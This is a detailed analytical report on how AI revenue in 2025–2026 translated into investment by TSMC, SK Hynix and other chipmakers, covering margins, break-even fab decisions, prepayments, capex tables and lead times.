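When total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than five years old provide less than 1% of it. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year, they would provide about 19%. Older chips would become even more important if the supply of new chips stopped for a long time, for example because Taiwan's fabs were lost.

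Few older chips are idle. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. SemiAnalysis found that AI labs were renewing their H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market for everyone else. An AI company that needs more compute can outbid another user for old chips, but this doesn't increase the world's total compute.

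## How does AI revenue turn into orders for new fabs?

AI revenue leads to new fabs only if chipmakers expect it to keep growing for years after the fabs open. An AI developer that earns an extra $60 billion a year needs about $200 billion of data centres, but only about $4 billion of that pays for leading-edge logic wafers. The foundry earns little of the money its wafers make possible, yet it would bear most of the loss if a new fab stood idle. Foundries are therefore more cautious than their customers, who have started to take on some of the risk by paying early and placing orders they can't cancel.

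### Who earns what

People and companies that use AI pay an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer rents compute from a cloud company, which buys accelerators from a chip designer. The designer buys wafers from a foundry, and the foundry buys machines from equipment makers. Some companies cover several steps. Google, for example, develops AI models, runs a cloud and designs chips.

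The table shows how money passes from the AI developer to the equipment maker. OpenAI's figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), and TSMC's come from the October call that 张 published. Nvidia's come from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) and secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). ASML's sales and margin come from its 2025 results.

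| Step | Revenue | Gross margin | Spending on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer (OpenAI) | $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Not published; adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | Mostly rents its compute |
| Cloud company | $10–13 billion a year per gigawatt rented out | Roughly 10–35% (estimate) | About $600 billion of capex in 2026 for the four largest, as forecast in March |
| Chip designer (Nvidia) | $115.8 billion, quarter to 25 October 2026 | 74.8% | $390 billion of supply commitments |
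| Foundry (TSMC) | $46.7 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 66.4% | $13.8 billion of capex in the quarter |
| Equipment maker (ASML) | €32.7 billion, 2025 | 52.8% | Expanding to build 30% more standard EUV machines in 2027 |

The cloud margin is a rough estimate. If a gigawatt of capacity needs $35 billion of chips and servers that last five years, and $15 billion of buildings and other equipment that last 15, it costs about $8 billion a year. Electricity adds $0.7 billion. A cloud company that charges $10 billion a year keeps 13% before interest, and one that charges $13 billion keeps 33%. Interest could eliminate the lower margin, since a company that borrowed the full $50 billion at 6% would owe $3 billion in interest in the first year.

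Most of the profit goes to companies that don't build fabs. Nvidia's net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, more than TSMC's entire revenue over nearly the same three months. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders, twice what TSMC spent on buildings and equipment. The industry as a whole could afford many more fabs, but TSMC, which would have to build them, earns much less from each chip than Nvidia does.

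OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs, and investors and lenders paid for the rest. Chip orders therefore depend both on what customers pay now and on what investors and lenders expect AI to earn later. In the March interview with Patel, the host said that OpenAI had just announced a $110 billion funding round and Anthropic a $30 billion one, and that each round could pay for its company's compute for the year.

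Cloud spending is also an imperfect guide to chip orders. Patel said that a large part of the $180 billion Google planned to spend in 2026 was for data centres opening in 2027 and deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. This spending shows that Google expects to buy chips in later years, but TSMC receives none of the money until Google or its suppliers order wafers.

### From $60 billion of revenue to 14 EUV machines

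Patel used Anthropic as an example. Its annualised revenue rose by $4 billion in January 2026 and $6 billion in February. If it kept adding $6 billion a month, it would add $60 billion in ten months. At the gross margin last reported in the press, Anthropic would need about $40 billion of rented compute a year to serve the new customers. The table combines this with his other estimates.

| What the revenue requires | Patel's estimate | For $60 billion a year |
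|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | About two-thirds of revenue | $40 billion a year |
| AI capacity | $10 billion of rent a year per gigawatt | 4 gigawatts |
| Data centres, including chips | $50 billion per gigawatt | $200 billion |
| 3 nm wafers | 55,000 per gigawatt | 220,000 |
| DRAM wafers | 170,000 per gigawatt | 680,000 |
| A year's work from EUV machines | 3.5 machines per gigawatt | 14 machines |

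The example covers only the compute that serves customers. Anthropic would need more for research and training.

At about $20,000 each, 220,000 wafers would bring TSMC $4.4 billion, or 2% of the $200 billion. Patel estimates that about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capex in 2026 goes to memory, and the same share of the $200 billion would be $60 billion. The 14 EUV machines would cost about $4.8 billion new, but they would last for many years.

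Spread over a year, the order comes to about 18,000 wafers a month. A fab that made 30,000 a month, the assumed full size of TSMC's second Arizona fab, could supply 6.5 gigawatts of chips a year. On Patel's ratios, each year's chips would support about $100 billion of new annual AI revenue.

The ratios can change quickly, however. If the developer raised its gross margin from a third to a half, $60 billion of revenue would need only $30 billion of compute, or 3 gigawatts and 165,000 wafers. Patel expected margins to rise a lot in 2026 because AI developers were so short of compute that they would have to charge more. Revenue from higher prices doesn't require more chips.

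Fab orders also depend more on how fast revenue grows than on how high it is. Once the 4 gigawatts are running, they can support the same $60 billion every year until the chips wear out or become obsolete. If AI revenue rose by $60 billion every year, chipmakers would need to produce the same 220,000 wafers each year, plus replacements for old chips. Their existing lines could do that. They would need new fabs only if the yearly increase got bigger, for example from $60 billion to $120 billion.

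Under what economists call the accelerator principle, investment depends on the change in demand, so a small slowdown in sales can cause a large drop in orders for equipment. If AI revenue stopped growing, AI companies would need new chips for serving customers only to replace old ones, even though they were earning as much as before. Better chips would make the drop larger because fewer of them could do the same work, while new uses that need more computing per dollar of revenue would reduce it.

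### Why each supplier plans for less

As Patel described, each supplier plans for a little less than its customer wants, and these cuts compound. If a cloud company, a chip designer, a foundry and an equipment maker each planned for a hypothetical 15% less than the company before them, the equipment maker would prepare for 52% of what the AI developer wanted.

Suppliers have good reasons to do this. Patel said that many data centres under construction could use either Nvidia's chips or another company's. Nvidia and Google can each honestly forecast winning the same building, and a foundry that added their forecasts together would count it twice. Customers also order too much on purpose. Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more from TSMC than it expected to need, then cut back during the year.

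TSMC also prefers customers whose demand is steady. Amazon uses TSMC's 3 nm process for both its Trainium accelerators and Graviton, its ordinary server processor. According to Patel, TSMC was much keener to supply wafers for Graviton because it expected demand for server processors to grow more slowly but more reliably. A boom in AI revenue can therefore affect TSMC's plans less than slower growth that TSMC considers reliable.

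Google's experience in 2025 shows how little extra capacity a chip buyer can get when it orders late. By Patel's account, Google raised its planned TPU production several times within six weeks early in the third quarter, largely because Anthropic wanted the chips. The increase was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC. When demand for Gemini later climbed and Google asked for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026 and suggested working on 2027. Patel inferred this from wafer orders and data-centre contracts, and said he didn't know exactly what had happened.

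A fab's owner can't easily put it to another use if the expected demand doesn't appear. Logic and memory fabs need different mixes of machines, and Patel said nobody could quickly convert one into the other. Even moving a memory fab to the next generation of DRAM takes a lot of new equipment. TSMC can refit its 5 nm tools for 3 nm, but this doesn't help if customers want less of both.

Memory makers had the most recent glut. They lost money in 2023, and Patel said that they built no new fabs for three or four years. Meanwhile, AI models began to work through problems in long chains of text, which takes a lot of memory. SemiAnalysis was predicting a shortage in 2024, but by Patel's account prices took about a year to reflect it, and memory makers then took another three to six months to start building. That delay was more than half as long as the two years or so it takes to build a fab. Given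 that construction time, he expected no significant new space for memory tools until late 2027 or 2028.

### How sure must a foundry be?

The decision to build comes down to the chance of filling the fab. Suppose that some extra capacity costs a foundry $5 billion a year, mostly for machines it can't return, and earns $9 billion a year if customers use all of it. If they use none, it earns nothing and the foundry still pays the $5 billion. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) The foundry breaks even when:

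Chance of filling the capacity × $9 billion = $5 billion

It should therefore build only if the chance is above 56%. Suppose a chip designer would earn $50 billion a year from the same wafers, after paying for them and everything else in its chips. If the designer had to cover the $5 billion itself, the investment would be worthwhile at any chance above 10%.

Between 10% and 56%, the designer would want the capacity and the foundry would refuse to build it, even if they agreed about the future of AI. A foundry can look short-sighted to its customers just because it earns less from success than they do.

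The real gap in earnings is larger than the one in this example. TSMC gets about $1.1 billion for the 3 nm wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs. If the 350,000 GPUs sold for $40,000 each, roughly the price of the older B300, Nvidia would take in $14 billion. At a gross margin of 75%, it would keep $10.5 billion, nearly ten times TSMC's revenue from the wafers.

TSMC's own threshold may be lower than 56%. Its production costs are about a third of its revenue, so if they were all fixed, it could break even with new capacity 34% full. But new fabs are initially less profitable than old ones. In July, TSMC expected the 2 nm ramp to reduce its gross margin by 3–4 percentage points in the second half of 2026.

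The fab also has to stay busy for years after it opens. TSMC spreads the cost of its machines over five years, so a fab approved in late 2026 and opened in 2029 would need customers until about 2034. In July, Wei said he believed demand would be very strong until "probably 2029, 2030", but he was not sure whether it would dip before then. Even this optimistic forecast ends at about the time such a fab would reach full output.

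A glut would also hurt TSMC's existing business. If it had to cut prices by 5% to fill its lines, it would lose nearly $9 billion a year on its 2026 revenue of about $176 billion. This is more than the yearly cost of the idle capacity in the example.

Higher prices would make building more attractive. If the foundry charged twice as much, the full capacity would earn $18 billion and the threshold would fall to 28%. Wei's refusal to sharply raise prices makes chips cheaper during a shortage, but it gives TSMC less reason to build. Patel made a similar point about ASML, which has never raised the price of its EUV machines by more than their performance improved.

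### Prepayments and firm orders

A customer that wants more capacity than its foundry would build can offer to cover part of the loss. If the customer pays a deposit that the foundry keeps when the capacity goes unused, the break-even chance becomes:

Chance needed = ($5 billion − deposit) ÷ ($9 billion − deposit)

| Deposit for each year of capacity | Chance the foundry needs |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
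| $2 billion | 43% |
| $4 billion | 20% |
| $5 billion | 0% |

Suppose both companies think the chance of filling the capacity is 40%. Without a deposit, the foundry would lose $1.4 billion a year on average by building. With a $4 billion deposit, it would gain $1 billion on average, and the designer would gain $17.6 billion. Both companies therefore have reason to agree to the deposit, which leads to capacity that the foundry would not have built without it.

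An order the customer can't cancel works much like a deposit, except that the foundry has to collect the money later. Customers can also pay for specific machines or production lines, as some reportedly offered to do at SK Hynix. Patel said Nvidia, Amazon and Google were already paying TSMC in advance for new capacity, and that Apple might eventually have to do the same to keep its place.

According to Patel, Nvidia offered orders it could not cancel or return, and perhaps deposits, to book capacity well before Google and Amazon did. TSMC checked that suppliers of circuit boards and memory could support the extra chips. This helps explain why Nvidia gets most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity.

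Nvidia's supply commitments have grown quickly. In March, Patel put its long-term contracts at $90 billion. The commitments were $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion by late October, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter at a gross margin of 71–72%, which implies costs of about $37 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than two and a half years of purchases. The $390 billion includes memory and other parts, so it doesn't show how much Nvidia has promised to TSMC.

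Suppliers are also taking a larger share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's forecast margin is about 3 percentage points lower than in the previous quarter, which amounts to roughly $4 billion a quarter at the new level of sales. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) links rising costs to a change in Nvidia's pricing plans. High memory prices are the most likely cause, and they give memory makers an incentive to build fabs, which TSMC's restrained prices don't provide.

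TSMC can build new fabs without its customers' cash. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and in the third quarter its operations brought in twice as much cash as it spent on capex. Prepayments are still useful to TSMC because the customer loses money if the demand doesn't appear. This makes a prepayment better evidence of what a customer expects than a forecast, which the customer can exaggerate at no cost.

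The same approach could in principle speed up ASML. Patel suggested that somebody could pay it $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV machines in two years, then sell that right to a chipmaker once machines ran short. Companies that saw the power shortage coming had done something similar with gas turbines. He doubted that ASML would agree, since it doesn't sell to just anyone. Even if it did, its suppliers would still need years to train new staff.

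A firm order protects TSMC only if the customer can pay. A collapse in AI spending would hurt most of TSMC's large customers at once, and TSMC might renegotiate orders rather than push a major customer towards bankruptcy. Nvidia is unusually strong financially, but its supply commitments equal six quarters of its recent net income, and that income would shrink in the same collapse.

Nvidia has also made commitments to its own customers, and Shilov reports that its total commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion. To the extent that Nvidia supports the companies that buy its chips, some of the demand for TSMC's chips depends on Nvidia's money as well as on what AI users pay. Wei said in July that TSMC did not finance its customers or their customers in this way.

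### Longer lead times and investment in steps

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that long lead times would slow the growth of compute even if investors stayed interested. The returns to more compute are uncertain and the costs are enormous, so investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to increase investment about tenfold, release products, see what the products earn, then decide whether to continue.

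Each step takes longer than the last because it requires something slower to build.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
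| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected growing lead times to delay this until about 2035.

Lead times also affect the chance of filling a fab. Suppose a company sees an 85% chance each year that the AI boom will continue (again an invented figure). The boom then has an 85% chance of lasting until a data centre opens in one year, but only a 61% chance of lasting three years and a 52% chance of lasting four. With a threshold of 56%, the company would build the data centre but not a fab that took four years to reach full output. Cloud companies can therefore expand much faster than foundries without being any more optimistic.

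Epoch AI acknowledged weaknesses in its argument. Investors might learn to predict returns before a product is on sale, and companies can shorten some projects, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers could also keep increasing the size of their training runs for a year or two by taking compute from other uses. Epoch AI remained confident that lead times would slow growth, but was less sure by how much.

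So far, AI developers have grown faster than that analysis assumed. By Patel's figures, OpenAI grew from 0.6 gigawatts to 2 gigawatts in 2025 (about 3.3-fold) and was heading for over 6 in 2026 (about threefold) and 12 in 2027 (about twofold). These figures are in power rather than dollars, and the last two are forecasts, but they put growth below Epoch AI's 2.2-fold trend only in 2027. OpenAI could grow this fast partly because cloud companies and investors committed money without waiting for the previous expansion to pay off.

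TSMC's behaviour fits the theory better. When it added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July, Wei refused to give a firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market and customer demand. TSMC can therefore stop after any of the new fabs. It has signalled to customers that more capacity could follow, but has committed to spending much less than $100 billion.

### Does TSMC invest too little?

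In *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson accused TSMC of holding back the whole AI industry. He noted that TSMC's capex fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT's release had led cloud companies to spend much more. Because fabs take years to build, he argued, those cuts caused the 2026 shortage. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all told investors that demand for their compute exceeded supply, which means they were losing revenue.

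Thompson accepted that TSMC was acting rationally. Most of a foundry's costs are for buildings and machines and don't fall when customers leave. But he argued that TSMC's caution moves the risk onto cloud companies instead of removing it. TSMC loses money on empty fabs if it builds too many, but if it builds too few, cloud companies lose sales, perhaps worth hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade. Those lost sales are harder to see because they don't appear in anyone's accounts.

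He thought that asking TSMC to build more would achieve little, and that only the fear of losing customers to Samsung or Intel would change its plans. He therefore argued that cloud companies should help make those rivals viable, even at considerable expense. A month later he said that large customers would have to share the risk of building fabs to avoid a shortage in 2029, according to Wallstreetcn's *In-depth interview with the founder of Stratechery* (2026).

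More logic fabs would have added little AI compute in 2025, because packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. Thompson's criticism of TSMC is stronger for 2026, when AI companies all moved to 3 nm. If TSMC had started another 3 nm fab in 2023, it would have been very useful by then, although memory makers would have had to expand too. They had cut back even more than TSMC, so they deserve at least as much of the blame.

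TSMC has become less cautious since Thompson's article, but it is still investing in line with its sales rather than betting on a much larger boom. In July it raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion, above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). Its revenue has grown almost as fast, so capex will be about 35% of revenue in 2026 at the middle of the budget, compared with about 34% in 2025. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

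In autumn 2026 it had some reason to hold back. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI said it was still growing rapidly.

Even the size of the revenue was unclear for a time. In September, many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) later explained that this figure counted sales through partners in full. On Patel's ratios, a supplier that believed the higher figure would have planned for an extra 1.3 gigawatts of chips, or about 73,000 wafers.

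Flat revenue can mean that customers don't want more AI, that they have moved to a competitor, or that the developer lacks the compute to serve them. Patel said in March that a lack of compute was limiting Anthropic's growth. That seems less likely for OpenAI, which had secured more compute than Anthropic. H100 rents remained high in the autumn, which suggests that other companies wanted any compute OpenAI didn't use. One developer's slow months are therefore weak evidence about total demand, but OpenAI's matter to suppliers because it has signed some of the largest compute contracts.

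Debt is another reason for caution. In late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, about half of the $600 billion of capex that Patel cited. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and financing of that kind makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others.

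A cloud company that relies on borrowing may have to cut its chip orders when lenders become nervous, even if its AI business is doing well. TSMC can inspect data centres and power supplies, but it can't check in advance whether cloud companies will be able to borrow in 2029.

Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter also suggests slower growth than the headline figure. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion, 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the next quarter includes an extra week. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, after growth of 20% in the previous quarter. Nvidia often beats its forecasts, and shortages of memory and wafers may be holding back its sales. But if sales levelled off at $130 billion a quarter, TSMC would need few fabs for Nvidia beyond those already running or under construction, even though Nvidia would be selling more chips than ever.

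## How did chipmakers respond to the AI spending of 2025 and 2026?

Chipmakers were slow to raise investment, and raised it by much less than AI sales had grown. Nvidia's data-centre revenue quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, while TSMC's capital spending rose by about a third. TSMC is raising its capital spending by another 50% in 2026, but most of the wafers from that spending will arrive in 2028 and 2029. Memory makers are also building new fabs, and SK Hynix now has long-term contracts, backed by deposits, for over half of its output in 2027 and 2028.

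### AI revenue and capex since 2021

The table is in billions of dollars. It uses company reports up to 2025, and forecasts or press reports for 2026.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at year end | Near 0 | Near 0 | 2 | 6 | Over 20 | About 50 (November) |
| Capex of the four largest cloud companies | 130 | 150 | 150 | 230 | 375 | About 600 (March forecast) |
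| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 11 | 15 | 48 | 115 | 194 | Over 400 (all products) |
| TSMC's revenue | 57 | 76 | 69 | 90 | 122 | About 176 |
| TSMC's capex | 30.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 40.9 | 60–64 |
| TSMC's capex as a share of revenue | 53% | 48% | 44% | 33% | 34% | About 35% |

OpenAI represents AI developers here because it has published a consistent series of revenue figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew even faster in 2025, from about $1 billion to about $9 billion. The cloud figures include Amazon's warehouses but leave out most leased equipment. The 2026 forecast probably includes some leases, so it overstates that year's growth a little. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its 2025 figure covers the year to January 2026.

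Chiam and colleagues pointed out that TSMC's capex passed its previous peak only in 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. In 2022, the four cloud companies spent about $4 for every dollar of TSMC's capex, and by 2025 they were spending $9.

TSMC could have kept up better if it had continued to spend the same share of its revenue on capex. That share fell from 53% in 2021 to 33% in 2024 and has barely risen since. At the 2021 share, TSMC would have spent about $65 billion in 2025 instead of $41 billion.

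The gap may widen again in 2027. TSMC said in October that it was too early to give a capex figure for that year. Analysts expected $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion, according to 张. That would be 21–45% more than in 2026. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expects cloud companies worldwide to raise their capex by over 60%. SK Hynix sells memory to those companies, so it has an interest in a high forecast, but it also sees their purchase plans.

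### TSMC's budget in 2026

TSMC raised both its capital budget and its sales forecast during the year.

| Date of earnings call | Capital budget for 2026 | Expected revenue growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | $52–56 billion | Close to 30% |
| 16 April | Towards the high end of $52–56 billion | Above 30% |
| 16 July | $60–64 billion | Slightly above 40% |
| 15 October | $60–64 billion | About 44% |

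Between January and October, the midpoint of TSMC's budget range rose by 15% and its revenue forecast by about 11%. On the company's July call, Wei said the main reason for the larger budget was growing demand. The second reason was rising tool prices, so part of the extra $8 billion buys the same machines at a higher price.

Wei had approached the January budget cautiously. When an analyst asked whether AI demand was real, he answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." He had spent three or four months talking to cloud companies, which showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and found the companies "very rich".

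The long-term forecast behind that budget soon looked too low. In January, TSMC expected its total revenue to grow by about 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, to roughly $275 billion. It expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by 55–60% a year, or about ninefold over the five years. After total growth of 36% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, TSMC would need to grow only 16% a year through 2029 to reach $275 billion. In July, Wei declined to give a new figure for AI growth, saying only that it would exceed the earlier forecast.

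TSMC increased its planned equipment purchases by more than its budget. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports a September talk by Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, at the trade show Semicon Taiwan. By the end of March 2026, TSMC needed 1.5 times as many tools as it had estimated in late 2025, and by July it needed 1.9 times as many.

If tools made up 70% of the January budget, a share assumed here only for illustration, they would have cost about $38 billion, and buying 90% more would have added $34 billion. TSMC raised the budget by only $8 billion. Some of the extra tools may be cheap ones for packaging and testing, since Wei said in July that testers were in short supply. But many probably won't arrive until 2027, because equipment makers can't deliver them sooner. The analysts' forecasts of higher capex in 2027 are consistent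 with this delay.

TSMC may struggle to spend its 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion. It spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third, for a total of $40.6 billion. It would have to spend another $19–23 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than in any earlier quarter. That is possible, since well over a third of its 2024 capital spending came in the fourth quarter. If TSMC falls short this time, the most likely cause is late equipment. In October, its chief financial officer acknowledged that tools were scarce but said TSMC had prepared by working with suppliers early.

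The AI boom has been increasing TSMC's income faster than TSMC has increased its investment. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in about NT$1.1 trillion ($35 billion) more than it spent on capex. That surplus is already larger than the one for all of 2025.

### When the new fabs will make wafers

Nearly 20 TSMC plants are under construction around the world, according to the transcript of the October call that 张 published. The article above the transcript gives nearly 25 projects, perhaps because it counts them differently. These are the lines that will add the most leading-edge capacity by 2028:

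| Site | Node | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, several fabs | 2 nm | Since late 2025, still expanding |
| Tainan, first additional fab | 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second additional fab | 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| First A14 lines | A14 | 2028 |

The three fabs due in 2028 will add little to that year's supply of AI chips, because output takes another year or two to ramp up.

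The 3 nm fabs are the clearest response to AI. TSMC said it was expanding the node, which had already reached its planned capacity, because of demand for AI. The 2 nm fabs are harder to attribute to AI, because TSMC builds capacity for every new node and would have needed them for phone chips anyway.

Earlier in 2026, TSMC showed customers a chart of its capacity plans. On the July call, an analyst said that the chart had 2 nm capacity growing by around 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it. Combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity would grow by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei answered that the plans were now bigger but gave no new numbers.

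Depreciation also shows the delay, because a company starts depreciating a machine only once it is in use. In January, TSMC expected its depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026. Its capex is on course to rise by about 50%. Much of the difference comes from spending on buildings and machines that can't yet make wafers.

### Memory makers build shells first

SK hynix's sales have grown even faster than Nvidia's. SK hynix (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion), far more than TSMC earned in the same quarter. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that revenue rose 328% from a year earlier. Most of this growth came from higher prices. SK hynix expects the amount of DRAM sold worldwide to rise by only about 25% in 2027.

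SK Hynix is adding capacity at three fabs in South Korea. Its M15X fab in Cheongju should reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The first fab at Yongin, a large new site south of Seoul, is due to start up in 2027, and another Cheongju fab, M17, will follow. The company said its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027 but didn't give a figure.

To limit the risk of another glut, SK Hynix is making these investments in stages. It will construct the buildings earlier than planned, open the cleanrooms one part at a time and order production tools as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. A building takes a long time to construct but costs much less than the machines inside. Having one ready lets SK Hynix respond to higher demand a year or more sooner. If demand falls, SK Hynix will have an empty building but won't have bought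 machines it doesn't need.

This approach helps only if equipment makers can deliver when SK Hynix decides to order. ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, so a company that delays ordering until it sees how demand develops may wait a long time for delivery.

SK Hynix also warned that more fabs would not necessarily mean much more memory. HBM takes more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM, and each new generation of DRAM increases memory per wafer by less than the last. The warning is technically sound, though it may also help to reassure investors who fear a glut.

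Its rivals have followed a similar timetable. Samsung said in November 2025 that it would resume work on its fifth production line at Pyeongtaek and begin production there in 2028. Micron expects the first wafers from its new fab in Idaho in mid-2027. In January 2026, it also agreed to buy a fab in Taiwan from the chipmaker Powerchip for $1.8 billion, mainly to get a finished cleanroom. Micron's capex rose from a very low level of about $7 billion in its 2023 financial year to $14 billion in 2025. In December 2025, it planned about $20 billion for 2026, nearly three times the 2023 figure.

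### Offers to pay for SK Hynix's machines

SK Hynix's customers offered to finance EUV machines and proposed investing in production lines that would make memory only for them, The Korea Times (2026) reported in May, citing six people.

SK Hynix was wary of these offers. It had plenty of cash, and two people said it feared that such deals would tie it to particular buyers and force it to sell to them at lower prices. One of them said that available capacity was "essentially zero" in any case. Customer funding for new production lines would therefore not have increased memory output in 2026.

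By October, SK Hynix preferred to secure customers' commitments through long-term agreements. It has these agreements with 14 major customers, including the largest cloud companies. They usually last five years, though some customers want longer contracts. Prices can move within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits to back up their promises to buy. The agreements give SK Hynix much of the security of a customer-funded line, but it still owns the machines and can sell the rest of its output to anyone.

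Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, argues that the memory industry's pattern of boom and bust is giving way to one based on contracts, at least for now. In earlier booms, memory makers raised production to meet demand, and prices collapsed when supply exceeded it. Long contracts let them match investment to customers' plans instead, as 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "최대 실적보다 중요한 건 사업 구조 변화"[종합]*, explains. But these agreements leave out nearly half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028. Its rivals are all expanding too, and the contracts don't stop the companies from together building too much capacity.

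SK Hynix could afford to build faster. It plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, mostly through share buybacks. That total is more than TSMC's capital budget for the year. SK Hynix could not have usefully spent all of that money on fabs at once, because cleanrooms and tools are in short supply. Still, a company that fully believed shortages would last until 2030 might have kept more of it for later construction.

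### How strongly did investment follow revenue?

One way to measure the response is to compare the growth of TSMC's capex with the growth of AI revenue:

Response = ln(growth factor of capex) ÷ ln(growth factor of AI revenue)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small changes, the response is close to the percentage change in capex divided by the percentage change in AI revenue, but logarithms also work when revenue grows many times over. A response of 0.5 means that capex rises by about 5% when AI revenue rises by 10%, and by about 41% when AI revenue doubles. A response of 1 means that both grow at the same rate.

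The table uses the middle of TSMC's budget, $62 billion, for 2026.

| AI spending or revenue | Growth | TSMC's capex | Growth | Lag | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2023–25 | 4.1-fold | 2023–25 | 1.3-fold | None | 0.2 |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2023–25 | 4.1-fold | 2024–26 | 2.1-fold | One year | 0.5 |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2022–24 | 7.7-fold | 2024–26 | 2.1-fold | Two years | 0.4 |
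| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2023–25 | 10-fold | 2024–26 | 2.1-fold | One year | 0.3 |
| Capex of the four cloud companies, 2023–25 | 2.5-fold | 2024–26 | 2.1-fold | One year | 0.8 |

Chipmakers responded to AI revenue with a lag of one or two years and an elasticity of about 0.3–0.5. Their elasticity to cloud capex was higher because cloud capex grew more slowly than AI revenue. Cloud companies were already spending heavily on ordinary data centres before the boom, so the same amount of AI spending was a smaller percentage increase for them.

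The response has also become stronger over time. Nvidia's data-centre revenue roughly tripled in 2023, and TSMC's capex fell slightly the next year, a response of about zero. The response to 2024's growth was 0.4, and the response to 2025's growth was 0.8. Three pairs of years are too few to establish a trend, but AI's growing share of TSMC's business is a good reason to expect one.

Accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or about $22 billion. If TSMC spends a fixed share of its revenue on capex, doubling accelerator sales raises capex by 18% when accelerators provide 18% of revenue, and by 50% when they provide half. TSMC's capex should therefore respond more strongly to accelerator sales as those sales become a larger share of revenue, even if the company becomes no more willing to take risks.

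The total delay between AI sales and the resulting increase in wafer output is much longer than the delay in the table. With a one-year lag, AI sales in 2025 influenced the 2026 budget, which Wei expects to increase output mainly in 2028 and 2029, three or four years after the sales. AI sales could multiply again or collapse in that time.

These estimates don't separate the capital spending caused by AI revenue from spending that would have happened anyway. Phones still brought in 29% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and phone makers want 2 nm chips too. TSMC would have raised its spending for the new node even without an AI boom, though probably by less. Including that spending biases the table's estimates of the response to AI upward.

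Prices make it harder to estimate new capacity from capex and wafer demand from Nvidia's revenue. TSMC said in January that adding the same monthly wafer capacity costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and that A14 will cost more still. Doubling capex therefore buys much less than twice as much new capacity. Nvidia's revenue includes the price of the memory in its products and a large profit margin, so it can grow faster than the number of wafers Nvidia needs.

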